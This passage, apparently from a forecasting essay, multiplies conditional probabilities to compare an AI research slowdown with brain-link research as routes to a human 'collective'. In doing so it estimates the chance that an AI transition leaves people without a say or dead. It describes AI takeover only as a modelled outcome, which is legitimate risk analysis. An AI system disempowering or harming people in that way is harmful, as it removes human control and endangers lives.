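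Most real policies would change several conditions at once. With inputs between the two extremes (0.8 for the transition, 0.6 for people surviving with a say, 0.5 for the technology and 0.3 for joining), the chance of a collective is 7.2%. Suppose governments agree to slow AI research, and this lowers the chance of a transition by 2100 to 0.7 but raises the chance of people surviving with a say to 0.75. The chance of a collective then rises to 7.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point.

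The slowdown has a much larger effect on the chance that the transition occurs and people lose their say or their lives, which falls from 32% to 17.5%. On these numbers, that reduction is twenty times the slowdown's effect on the chance of a collective. Someone who mainly wants a collective would do better to support research on safe brain links, because raising the chance that the technology works from 50% to 60% would make a collective 1.4 percentage points more likely, about twice the gain from the slowdown.
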